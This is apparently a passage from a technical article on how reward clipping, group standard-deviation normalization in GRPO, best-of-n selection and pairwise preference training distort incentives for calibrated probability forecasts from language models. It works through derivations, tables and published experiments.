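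The floor matters most when the question is about a small probability. If a model assigns a 1 in 500 chance to a dam failing this year, its expected reward under the floor is higher if it reports zero than if it reports 1 in 500. Anyone who multiplies the reported zero by the cost of a failure will get an expected loss of zero and conclude that insurance is unnecessary. Calibration statistics would barely change, since replacing 0.2% with 0 adds at most 0.002 to ECE.

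Clipping the report avoids the incentive to say zero, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish rare events from very rare ones. With a limit of 0.001, probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in a million have the same set of best reports. The limit should therefore be well below the smallest probability that anyone will act on.

The same applies to answers that are almost certainly right. A model that gets 99.8% of simple sums right should report 99.8%, but a floor of 0.001 under the log reward gives it a higher expected reward for reporting 100%. The difference hardly matters for one sum. But in a calculation with 500 such steps, the chance of getting every step right would be 37% if errors were independent, while reports of 100% would imply no risk of error.

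### Reward clipping in Atari agents

Reward clipping became common in reinforcement learning through Atari games, whose scores vary widely in scale. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent trained on seven games with the same settings. Training replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1. This limited the size of the updates, so one learning rate worked for all the games. The paper acknowledges that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later agents clipped rewards to the range from -1 to 1, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lists this among the standard Atari settings.

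The clipping changed what the agents learned to do. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost can earn up to 1,600. Both rewards become 1 after clipping, so the agent had no more incentive to eat ghosts than pellets. When all rewards are positive, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how many points it earns.

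Clipping rewards is often a good strategy in Atari games, but not always. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve and limits performance in others. Forecasting resembles the games where clipping fails, because the rare large penalty for a confident error keeps reports honest.

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the agent's learning targets, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it also adjusts the last layer of the network so that the agent's predictions stay the same. Large rewards remain larger than small ones, and the updates still have a manageable size. In tests on 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 and learned to hunt ghosts. It did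 worse on some others. In Time Pilot it went after the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run.

Pop-Art's advantage was much clearer when one agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), it raised the agent's median score from 60% to 111% with clipped rewards and from 0.3% to 107% with unclipped rewards, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. Some later agents used squashing instead, and *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards.

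### Standard ranges applied to proper scores

A range that suits one reward can ruin another. The table shows what the default range of NVIDIA's optional clamp, 0 to 1, and the Atari range do to common scores for yes-or-no events:

| Reward | Original range | Clipped to 0 to 1 | Clipped to -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | -1 to 0 | every report earns 0 | no change |
| Brier plus 1 | 0 to 1 | no change | no change |
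| Brier summed over both outcomes | -2 to 0 | every report earns 0 | best report is 0 or 1 |
| Log | minus infinity to 0 | every report earns 0 | best report is 0 or 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier | -1 to 1 | best confidence is 1 | no change |

Ye and colleagues use the summed Brier reward. Clipping it at a minimum of -1 would halve its range, which is the same as capping the ordinary Brier penalty at 0.5, so the best report for any belief above one half would be 1. The clipping values in their published settings, 0.20 and 0.28, limit the size of each update, not the reward.

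The last row shows Damani and colleagues' reward. A right answer receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on the model's stated confidence, and a wrong one receives between -1 and 0. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 leaves the reward for right answers unchanged and removes every penalty for wrong ones. A model that thinks its answer has a 10% chance of being right would then do best by reporting 100% confidence.

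## Why does dividing by the group's standard deviation make forecasts extreme?

When all the rollouts in a group share one outcome, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores gives the likelier outcome more weight than its probability warrants. If a model assigns an event a high probability, its rollouts usually get similar scores when the event happens and widely spread scores when it doesn't. Division enlarges the small differences and shrinks the large ones, so the rare, large penalties that keep reports honest have much less effect, and training pushes reports toward 0 or 1.

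### One group, before and after

Take again the four rollouts that report 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on an event with a believed probability of 0.7. Their Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it does not. Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation for that outcome gives:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average | Average without division |
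|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -1.39 | +1.08 | -0.64 | -0.0175 |
| 0.6 | -0.37 | +0.56 | -0.09 | +0.0125 |
| 0.7 | +0.42 | -0.06 | +0.28 | +0.0225 |
| 0.9 | +1.33 | -1.58 | +0.46 | -0.0175 |

With division, the report of 0.9 has the highest average advantage instead of the honest one.

The division multiplies the advantages by 11.3 if the event happens and by 4.8 if it does not. The believed odds of 2.33 to 1 therefore become 5.54 to 1 under the outcome-weight formula, so this update favors a report of 0.85.

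### Which normalizations depend on the outcome

Subtracting the group's mean reward only multiplies the expected update by 1 - 1/G, and a leave-one-out baseline avoids this shrinkage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the two kinds of advantage differ by exactly this factor for every rollout. In the group above, if the event happens, the report of 0.9 gets a reward 0.157 above the average of the other three. Ordinary centering gives it three quarters of that, or 0.1175. Leaving the rollout out of the standard deviation as well wouldn't make the division safe, because the other rollouts are scored on the same outcome, so their standard deviation still depends on it.

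Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch distorts forecasts much less. Suppose a batch contains 128 questions like this one, with independent outcomes, and the code divides every centered reward by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch. One question's outcome hardly changes that standard deviation, so the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.702. *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends batch-wide normalization and describes it as unbiased, which is nearly true for a batch of this size if the outcomes are independent. But 128 questions about the same election may have only a few independent outcomes, and with one question in the batch, the method is the same as dividing by the group's standard deviation.

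A slow running average from earlier batches, like the one in Pop-Art, doesn't depend on the current outcome at all if the code updates it after the division. It only changes the size of the updates over time. The table compares the options for a belief of 0.7:

| Step | Does the multiplier depend on this outcome? | Report favored |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean | No | 0.70 |
| Subtract the mean of the other rollouts | No | 0.70 |
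| Divide by the group's standard deviation | Yes | 0.85 |
| Divide by the standard deviation of 128 independent questions | Slightly | 0.702 |
| Divide by a running average from earlier batches | No | 0.70 |

### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues derive the general formula. Let q_k be the believed probability of outcome k, and let s_k be the standard deviation of the model's scores across its possible reports when k happens. The code adds a small constant e to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

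If k happens, a large group's standard deviation is close to s_k, so the code multiplies every centered score by 1/(s_k + e). By the outcome-weight formula, the update for a strictly proper score then favors the report

t_k = [q_k/(s_k + e)] / [sum over all outcomes j of q_j/(s_j + e)].

If the belief q gives every outcome a nonzero probability, this target equals q only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome.

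The formula applies to a single update. The spreads depend on what the model currently reports, so the target changes as training changes the model, and the whole run does not maximize any fixed objective.

### From 0.70 to certainty

For a yes-or-no event, the effect is easiest to calculate when the reports cluster closely around some value p. By the slope form, the spreads s_1 and s_0 are then in the ratio (1 - p) to p. Ignoring e, dividing by them gives

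target odds = believed odds × reported odds.

Suppose a model believes 0.7 and reports numbers close to 0.7. The odds for both the belief and the reports are about 2.33, so the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.44, which corresponds to a target of 0.84. If training moves the reports to 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and once the reports reach 0.93, the target is 0.97. For any belief above one half, the target stays above the current reports, so the reports can't settle at any value below 1.

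The weight w from the slope form cancels, so it doesn't matter which smooth, strictly proper score with positive w the developer chose. In a tight cluster, a report that is one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of +1 if the event happens and -1 if it does not. On average that is

q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1,

which is 0.4 for a belief of 0.7, wherever the reports currently are. The linear score from the snow example has the same slope, so the division has turned a strictly proper score into an improper one.

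This calculation also works for small groups. When the reports are close together, the scores are nearly a linear function of them, so standardizing the scores is nearly the same as standardizing the reports, with the sign reversed if the event doesn't happen. With only two rollouts, the reports don't need to be close together. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The higher report gets the positive advantage if the event happens and the negative one if it doesn't, so reports of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same pair of advantages as reports of 0.69 and 0.70.

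The pressure toward extreme reports is weak for beliefs near one half. At a belief of 0.51 the average advantage is only 0.02, so a short training run may leave the report almost unchanged while moving the report for a belief of 0.8 to the end of the scale.

### Why training can look healthy at first

Bereket and Leskovec found that the distortion depends on how concentrated the reports are. They estimated advantages for an event with a probability of 0.7 under three distributions of reports, using groups of 1,000. When the reports were spread evenly across the scale, the standardized advantages closely matched the correct ones. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, dividing by the standard deviation favored overconfident reports, and the effect was stronger when the reports were already extreme.

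The tilted-target formula gives the same pattern. The table shows the calculation for the Brier reward and the same three distributions, with reports free to take any value between 0 and 1:

| Distribution of reports | Spread if the event happens | Spread if it does not | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.70 |
| Peaking at 0.7 | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.79 |
| Mostly above 0.95 | 0.0016 | 0.037 | 0.98 |

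A model that starts with widely scattered reports can therefore improve at first, because the updates pull its reports toward its belief. The distortion grows as the reports converge, so a developer who checks calibration only at the start of the run might miss it.

The constant e could limit the drift if it were large enough. Suppose the reward is the Brier reward, the belief is 0.7 and the reports have a standard deviation of 0.05. By the cluster calculation, the reports settle at about 0.94 when e is 0.01, 0.77 when e is 0.1 and 0.71 when e is 1. When e is 1, the division does little except scale the whole update.

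Ye and colleagues' standardized runs used a constant of 0.000001, which is far too small to help. If fifteen rollouts report 0.90, one reports 0.91 and the event happens, the standard deviation of the Brier rewards is nearly 0.0005, almost 500 times the constant.

### Three or more outcomes

With several outcomes, division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that division never flattens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. If the spreads are ordered differently, it can.

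For example, suppose a model's honest forecast is 40% for a favorite and 30% for each of two rivals. Its rollouts give the favorite slightly different chances near 40% and always split the rest equally between the rivals. Under either the Brier or the log reward, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.5 times as large when the favorite wins as when a rival does. Dividing by it lowers the target for the favorite to about 31% and raises each rival's to about 35%, which puts the favorite behind both rivals.

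This is consistent with the yes-or-no result, because the rollouts in effect differ only in the probability they give to the favorite winning. In the model's belief that probability is below one half, so dividing by the standard deviation pushes the reported probability toward 0.

If the disagreement is spread across all the outcomes, sharpening is more likely. Suppose each rollout multiplies the three probabilities by separate, equally variable random factors close to 1, then rescales them to add up to 1. Under the log reward, the target is about 44% for the favorite and about 28% for each rival. Real disagreement among rollouts could resemble either example, so a developer can't predict from the formula alone which way a multiple-choice forecaster will drift.

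### Experiments that isolate the division

Bereket and Leskovec trained a minimal model on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the model chose a single report from 0.01 to 0.99. With the log reward and division by the group's standard deviation, the model learned to report 0.01 for every category with a probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it.

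The resulting ECE of 0.239 is almost exactly what these reports should produce. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, "yes" happens 75% of the time on average in the categories where its true probability is above one half, which is 0.24 below the report.

In the other experiment, the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a measured pattern of activity in human cells. The data came from a real screen of about 2,000 genes, with equal numbers of strong and weak effects. The model reported a whole-number percentage from 1 to 99, and training used the log reward and groups of four. The model was tested on genes absent from the training data.

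| Method | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene task | AUROC, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

A model that always answered 1% or 99% with 67% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.32, so the GRPO model's forecasts had moved most of the way to those extremes, a shift that the accuracy figures don't show.

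The comparison probably overstates how much calibration a careful developer would lose with GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested every method at the same late point in training, although GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall early in the run. Stopping when the reward began to fall would have given a better-calibrated model, but it would also have ended the model's learning from the data.

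They also found that clipping the policy ratio, which limits the size of each update, doesn't cause overconfidence. In the simulation, they took ten update steps per batch with either a loose limit of 0.2 or a very tight one of 0.001. Under both limits, ECE was 0.239 with division by the standard deviation and 0.008 or less for every method without it.

### The ablation on a forecasting agent

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive before making each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, many with more than two possible outcomes, and used groups of 16. They compared one pair of runs with the Brier reward and another with the log reward. Within each pair, the runs differed only in whether the code divided by the group's standard deviation.

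The table shows the results on 3,188 later forecasts. The Brier error is the squared error summed over all outcomes, so lower is better, while a log score closer to zero is better. Each unusable forecast received the worst possible score.

| Training reward | Division by the group's spread | Unusable forecasts | Brier error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | -2.005 |
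| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | -1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | -2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | -1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier error of 0.731, so by this measure training with division made it worse than no training.

Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable forecasts. Without them, the errors would be about 0.714 and 0.672, which would cut the gap from 0.090 to about 0.042. Under the log reward, both runs produced few unusable forecasts, and the gap stays above 0.09. The log runs are therefore clearer evidence that division worsens the probabilities themselves.

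Ye and colleagues also compared each pair only on forecasts that were usable in both runs. Division still made the scores significantly worse, while the differences in accuracy weren't significant. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the worsening came from reliability rather than resolution. The models trained with division still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but their forecasts were too extreme.

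The proof behind the tilted target assumes that all rollouts have the same evidence, but these agents ran their own searches, so two rollouts might report different probabilities because they had read different articles. The results suggest that the overconfidence carries over to this setting. However, the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

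### Forecasting systems that drop the division

Forecasting researchers were removing the division before this ablation. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket with the Brier reward. With standard GRPO, many of its forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and 39.3% were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Without the division, 7.9% were in those two tenths.

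That comparison doesn't show by itself that the extreme forecasts were wrong, since some events are almost certain. Polymarket's prices had a mean squared error of 0.151 on the test questions, lower than any of the models', so 7.9% could even be too few. Calibration is better evidence. After training on about ten times as many questions, the version without division had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market.

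Turtel and colleagues' explanation for the overconfidence is much like the one based on the tilted target. An overconfident forecaster gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss closer in size.

Their experiment also shows a possible drawback of removing the division. The model trained without it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer or wrote broken sentences. They warn that updates without the division are more sensitive to outliers, though the Brier reward's limited range reduces that risk. For the larger training runs, they added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and they cut off very long responses. These measures reduced the broken text but didn't eliminate it.

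In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) dropped the division for a different reason when they trained *OpenForecaster*, an 8-billion-parameter model. They say that removing it stabilizes training when the rewards in a group barely differ, and they cite Damani and colleagues as a precedent. They don't mention proper scoring as a reason. They trained the model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Each rollout gives a name or other short answer and a probability that it is right. They don't report a run with the division for comparison.

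Their reason makes sense when the rewards in a group differ only slightly. If eight rollouts earn almost the same reward, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes their advantages about as large as those in a group whose rewards differ widely.

### When each rollout has its own outcome

The distortion is different when rollouts give their own answers, because some can be right while others are wrong. In a very large group, the standard deviation is nearly the same whether any particular rollout is right or wrong, so dividing by it multiplies both of that rollout's possible rewards by nearly the same number. The honest confidence remains optimal, and the division changes only how much the question counts in training.

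Several papers have worked out this reweighting for the correctness reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that training without division maximizes the chance of a right answer, averaged over questions. Call that chance c. With division and a large group, training instead maximizes the average of

2·arcsin(√c),

whose slope is 1/√(c(1 - c)). A question that the model gets right 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much, per unit of improvement, as one it gets right half the time. With a larger constant e, the objective moves back toward the plain average.

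On a single question, maximizing the arcsine or the chance itself gives the same answer, because the two rise together. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer a transformed chance to the plain one. They add that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would reach the same optimum under any of these objectives.

The extra weight is smaller in groups of realistic size. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with eight rollouts, the expected update is 54% of its large-group value for a question with a 5% success rate and 93% for one with a 50% success rate. This reduces the weight of the 5% question relative to the 50% question from 2.3 to about 1.3.

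This happens because many groups contain only right answers or only wrong ones. Every rollout in such a group gets the same correctness reward, so the group has no effect on training. For a large set of mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of these groups at 44% with eight rollouts per group.

Adding a reward for calibrated confidence restores a training signal to groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can then distort the confidence. Suppose all eight rollouts are right, four with a confidence of 0.90 and four with 0.91. With correctness plus the Brier reward, the two sets of rewards differ by 0.0019, and division turns them into advantages of -1 and +1. If four rollouts are right and four are wrong, all with a confidence of 0.90, the rewards differ by 1.8, but the advantages are again +1 and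 -1. An extra percentage point of confidence in the first group therefore counts as much as being right in the second. Without division, it would count about 1/950 as much.

All-right and all-wrong groups don't cancel out. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers are all right and almost none are all wrong. The all-right groups push its confidence up, and mixed groups push back only weakly because differences in correctness make their standard deviation large.

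With 64 rollouts, only about one group in 850 would contain only right answers. So independent correctness keeps forecasts honest only when groups are large enough that nearly all of them contain both right and wrong answers. If the rollouts all give the same answer, they share an outcome and the original problem returns.

### The case for dividing

The best evidence for dividing by the standard deviation comes from mathematics problems. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) argue that the division adapts the size of each update to the question. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster with normalization than without it. They also measured the quantities in their proof while training on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. In 7-billion-parameter models, however, the normalization schemes performed about equally well. They say this fits their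 theory, which predicts a benefit only when questions differ enough from one another.

A small experiment on GSM8K in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also showed little difference. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy after 80 steps of standard GRPO. Removing both the division and a separate adjustment for response length gave 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

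*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that repeated GRPO updates on right-or-wrong rewards raise the chance of success above the reference model's. This is desirable for a mathematics problem, where the model should put all its probability on right answers, but a forecaster that puts all its probability on the more likely outcome is overconfident. Results from mathematics are therefore little evidence about whether dividing by the standard deviation is safe for forecasting.

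Division can also change where training settles under other group-dependent rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a bonus for giving varied answers. Division shifted the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and the shift didn't grow or shrink steadily with group size. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight.

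Developers who remove the division may need to adjust other settings. Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends on the scale of the rewards and the contents of the batch. Brier advantages are often a few hundredths, while standardized ones are around 1. A fixed multiplier, or a running average from earlier batches, can restore the update size without favoring either outcome.

### Defaults in training libraries

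Most of the main libraries divide by the group's standard deviation unless the user changes a setting:

- Hugging Face's trainer does so by default. Setting *scale_rewards* to *False* removes the division, and setting it to *"batch"* keeps the group's mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation.
- verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to set *norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo* to *False* to turn the division off. Bereket and Leskovec used this library for the gene task.
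- SWIFT's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* lists standardization by the group's mean and standard deviation as the default, with a leave-one-out baseline as an alternative.
- rLLM centers rewards within each group and makes the division optional.
- inclusionAI, which develops the AReaL library, lists the batch's mean and standard deviation for GRPO.

Training with "GRPO" can therefore create different incentives depending on the implementation. In AReaL's listed configuration, the divisor would barely depend on any one outcome, provided the batch contains many independent questions. With the defaults in Hugging Face's trainer, the same questions and the same Brier reward would push the forecaster's reports toward 0 and 1.

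## What does best-of-n selection reward?

Best-of-n selection means sampling n responses and using only the one that scores highest. Developers may train a model on the best score in each group or fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses. Even with a strictly proper score, both methods favor varied or extreme reports over honest ones, because a report counts only if it outscores the others in its group. Developers may also pick one answer from several when someone uses the model, which changes what the stated confidence means.

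### Training on the best score in a group

Suppose two rollouts forecast an event with a believed probability of 0.7, and the training reward is the higher of their two Brier rewards:

| Reports | Average best reward |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | -0.21 |
| 0.7 and 0 | -0.063 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 |

The honest pair does worst. With reports of 0 and 1, one rollout is always exactly right, so the best reward is always 0.

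A dishonest report doesn't lower the best reward when it scores lower than the other rollout's report, because only the higher score counts. If the other rollout honestly reports 0.7, a report of 0.9 raises the best reward by 0.08 if the event happens and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't. A report of 0.5 raises it by 0.24 if the event doesn't happen and leaves it unchanged if it does.

The rollouts can't agree on who will say 0 and who will say 1, because the code samples them independently from the same model. The model's best policy is therefore to randomize. Let G be the share of its reports at or below a threshold x. All n reports fall at or below x with probability G^n, and all fall above it with probability (1 - G)^n. By the slope form, the expected loss at that threshold is

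w(x)·[q(1 - x)·G^n + (1 - q)·x·(1 - G)^n].

For n of at least 2, this is smallest when

G/(1 - G) = (odds of x / odds of q)^(1/(n - 1)).

The weight w cancels, so the best policy is the same for every smooth, strictly proper score with positive w. With a belief of 0.5 and two rollouts, this policy draws each report uniformly between 0 and 1. If the belief is 0.7 instead, 30% of reports are below 0.5 and 21% are above 0.9, and the higher of the two Brier rewards averages -0.145. With eight rollouts, about two thirds of reports are below 0.01 or above 0.99.

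The median report still equals the belief, so someone could recover the belief by sampling the model many times, but not from a single response.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a choice between two options. One option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the probability that the first option gives the 1 is 0.75. With a single try, the best policy always picks the first option. When only the best of several tries counts, the best policy mixes the two, picking the first option 75% of the time with two tries and 63% with three.

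If the payoffs are known and fixed, however, the best policy always picks the better option, no matter how many tries it gets. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, show that the objective can still help with learning in that case. When the policy is far from the best action, the updates first make its actions more varied, then less varied as it approaches the optimum. This temporary exploration suits a mathematics problem that the model can learn to solve. But a forecaster is still uncertain about the outcome after training, so it still has an incentive to spread its reports.

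Researchers who predict the movements of cars and pedestrians ran into this problem earlier. A popular loss in that field counts only the error of the closest of N predicted paths. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, argue that for large N, a model trained with this loss learns roughly the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to integrate to 1. For a bell curve, this raises the standard deviation by 41%. In a numerical test with a bell curve and 256 samples, the square root gave the lowest loss of the powers of the density they tried.

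They state the result for any number of dimensions, but the square root seems to be right only for a single quantity. In two dimensions, the distance to the nearest sample falls more slowly as the density rises, and the same calculation gives a power of 2/3. Minimizing the loss would still produce too much spread, but less than with the square root.

For language models, the corresponding objectives are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and max@k, which extends pass@k to graded rewards. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a max@k training method that transforms the rewards within each group. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) leaves out division by the group's standard deviation, which biases the updates. That avoids the distortion from standardization, but an unbiased method still rewards spreading reports because that incentive comes from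 the objective itself.

Studies such as *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) evaluate these methods by how often the model finds a right answer. No one seems to have directly tested how training on the best proper score in a group affects a model's calibration.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gets variety in a different way, by training a model to list several possible answers in one response. It reports better calibration for the set as a whole than in models trained to give a single answer. A reader can then see the uncertainty in the response itself.

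### Fine-tuning on the winners

In filtered fine-tuning, the code samples several forecasts for a question whose outcome is known, keeps the one with the best score and trains the model to imitate it. The best score always goes to the highest forecast if the event happened and to the lowest if it didn't. If the forecasts are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the code keeps either 0.9 or 0.5, and never 0.6 or 0.7.

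To see where repeated rounds lead, take a model that reports 1 with frequency m and 0 otherwise. If the event happens, a report of 1 wins unless all n reports are 0. If it doesn't happen, a report of 1 wins only if all n reports are 1. After fine-tuning on many such questions, the new frequency is

m' = q·(1 - (1 - m)^n) + (1 - q)·m^n.

This assumes that the model learns to reproduce the winners' frequencies exactly. If it starts with some reports of each kind, repeating the step leads to these shares of reports of 1:

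| Responses per question | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 72% | 100% |
| 16 | 70% | 93% |

The model ends up always reporting 1 when n(1 - q) is at most 1. Suppose only a small share s of its reports are still 0. A group of n responses then contains a 0 about n·s of the time, and that 0 is selected if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 - q. After one round, the share of zeros is therefore about n(1 - q)·s. At a belief of 0.7, n(1 - q) is 0.9 for three responses, so the zeros disappear, and 1.2 for four, so some remain. With 16 responses, the model ends up always reporting 1 if its belief is at least 0.9375.

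With a large group, the frequency of 1s is close to the model's belief, but no single report is honest. If the belief is 0.7, the model outputs 1 in about 70% of its responses and 0 in the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for honest reports and 0.25 for always reporting one half.

Starting with moderate reports doesn't avoid the problem, because the formula also holds if m is the share of reports above any given threshold. Suppose a model's reports vary between 0.6 and 0.8 and its belief is 0.7. With four responses per question, it ends up reporting 0.8 in 88% of responses and 0.6 in the other 12%. This assumes that fine-tuning only changes how often the model gives each of its existing reports. A real model might also learn a general habit of giving more extreme reports.

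Selection causes all of this drift. With n = 1, the formula gives m' = m, so training on unselected samples should not change the frequencies. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own answers. When they sampled exactly from the model and trained on each answer once, the randomness of its answers stayed flat, although they ran this version only once. Under their standard recipe, which left out unlikely words during sampling and trained on each answer twice, the randomness fell by 60% over four rounds. A forecasting pipeline with similar settings could therefore become overconfident faster than the formula predicts.

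### Filters in forecasting systems

To train a forecasting system, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, generated 73,632 forecasts with reasoning and kept only those that scored better than the human crowd on the same question. They warned that this filter could cause overconfidence, so they also discarded any forecast more than 0.15 from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast to make the training targets. This left 13,253 examples, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

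Suppose the crowd's forecast and the model's belief are both 0.7, but the model responds with 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. The 0.8 beats the crowd when the event happens and the 0.6 beats it when the event doesn't, so the surviving forecasts average 0.74. Two safeguards limit the error: averaging each surviving forecast with the crowd's lowers the mean to 0.72, and the 0.15 limit keeps every target within 0.075 of the crowd's forecast. An honest response of 0.7 never survives, because it only ties with the crowd.

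The finished system was well calibrated and, on validation questions, slightly underconfident near 0 and 1. Its mean squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.149 for the crowd. But the system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from an ordinary one, and averaging forecasts tends to make them less extreme. The result shows that filtered fine-tuning can be part of a calibrated system, but not how well the safeguards worked, because the researchers didn't test a version without them.

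A more recent filter has a different bias. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) fine-tunes a model to predict whether a behavior will emerge in another model from its training data. For each case, the code draws up to 20 forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest squared error, provided that error is below 0.25, which requires the forecast to be on the right side of one half. The base model tended to predict too low, so it usually passed when the behavior didn't emerge (87%) and rarely when it did. Training on the surviving examples therefore makes the model predict "no" more often, and the paper acknowledges that this shift is hard to separate from better reasoning.

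Filtering answers by correctness is less risky for calibration than filtering forecasts by score. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same tasks. For mathematics and trivia questions, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers gave better calibration than GRPO or training on preferences. This filter depends only on the answer, so it doesn't favor an extreme stated probability. The training data also included questions that asked the model to evaluate answers, which may explain part of the benefit.

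### Ranking forecasts in pairs

Ranking two forecasts by their scores has the same effect as best-of-n selection with n = 2. Like standardization in a group of two, it keeps the order of the scores and discards the margin. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 probability, a report of 0.9 beats an honest 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, although its average Brier reward is lower. Forecasting tournaments with a single prize create a similar incentive for people, since a bold forecast can win more often than an honest one.

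Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on ranked pairs, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If a model starts out equally likely to report 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.9 wins 70% of the comparisons, the optimum under DPO has odds of (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) in favor of 0.9, or about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

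Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two 14-billion-parameter models in this way, with β at 0.1. Each model wrote two different forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket, and the researchers ranked the pair by distance from the outcome. They also trained control models on randomly ranked pairs. On 2,300 later questions, the results were:

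| Model | Mean squared error | Errors below 0.05 | Errors above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, base | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Phi-4, random ranking | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-4, ranked by outcome | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, base | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, random ranking | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ranked by outcome | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

Very good and very bad forecasts both became more common, as one would expect if the reports became more extreme. The average still improved, so more extreme reports helped on balance, perhaps because the base models had been too cautious. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training made their models hedge.

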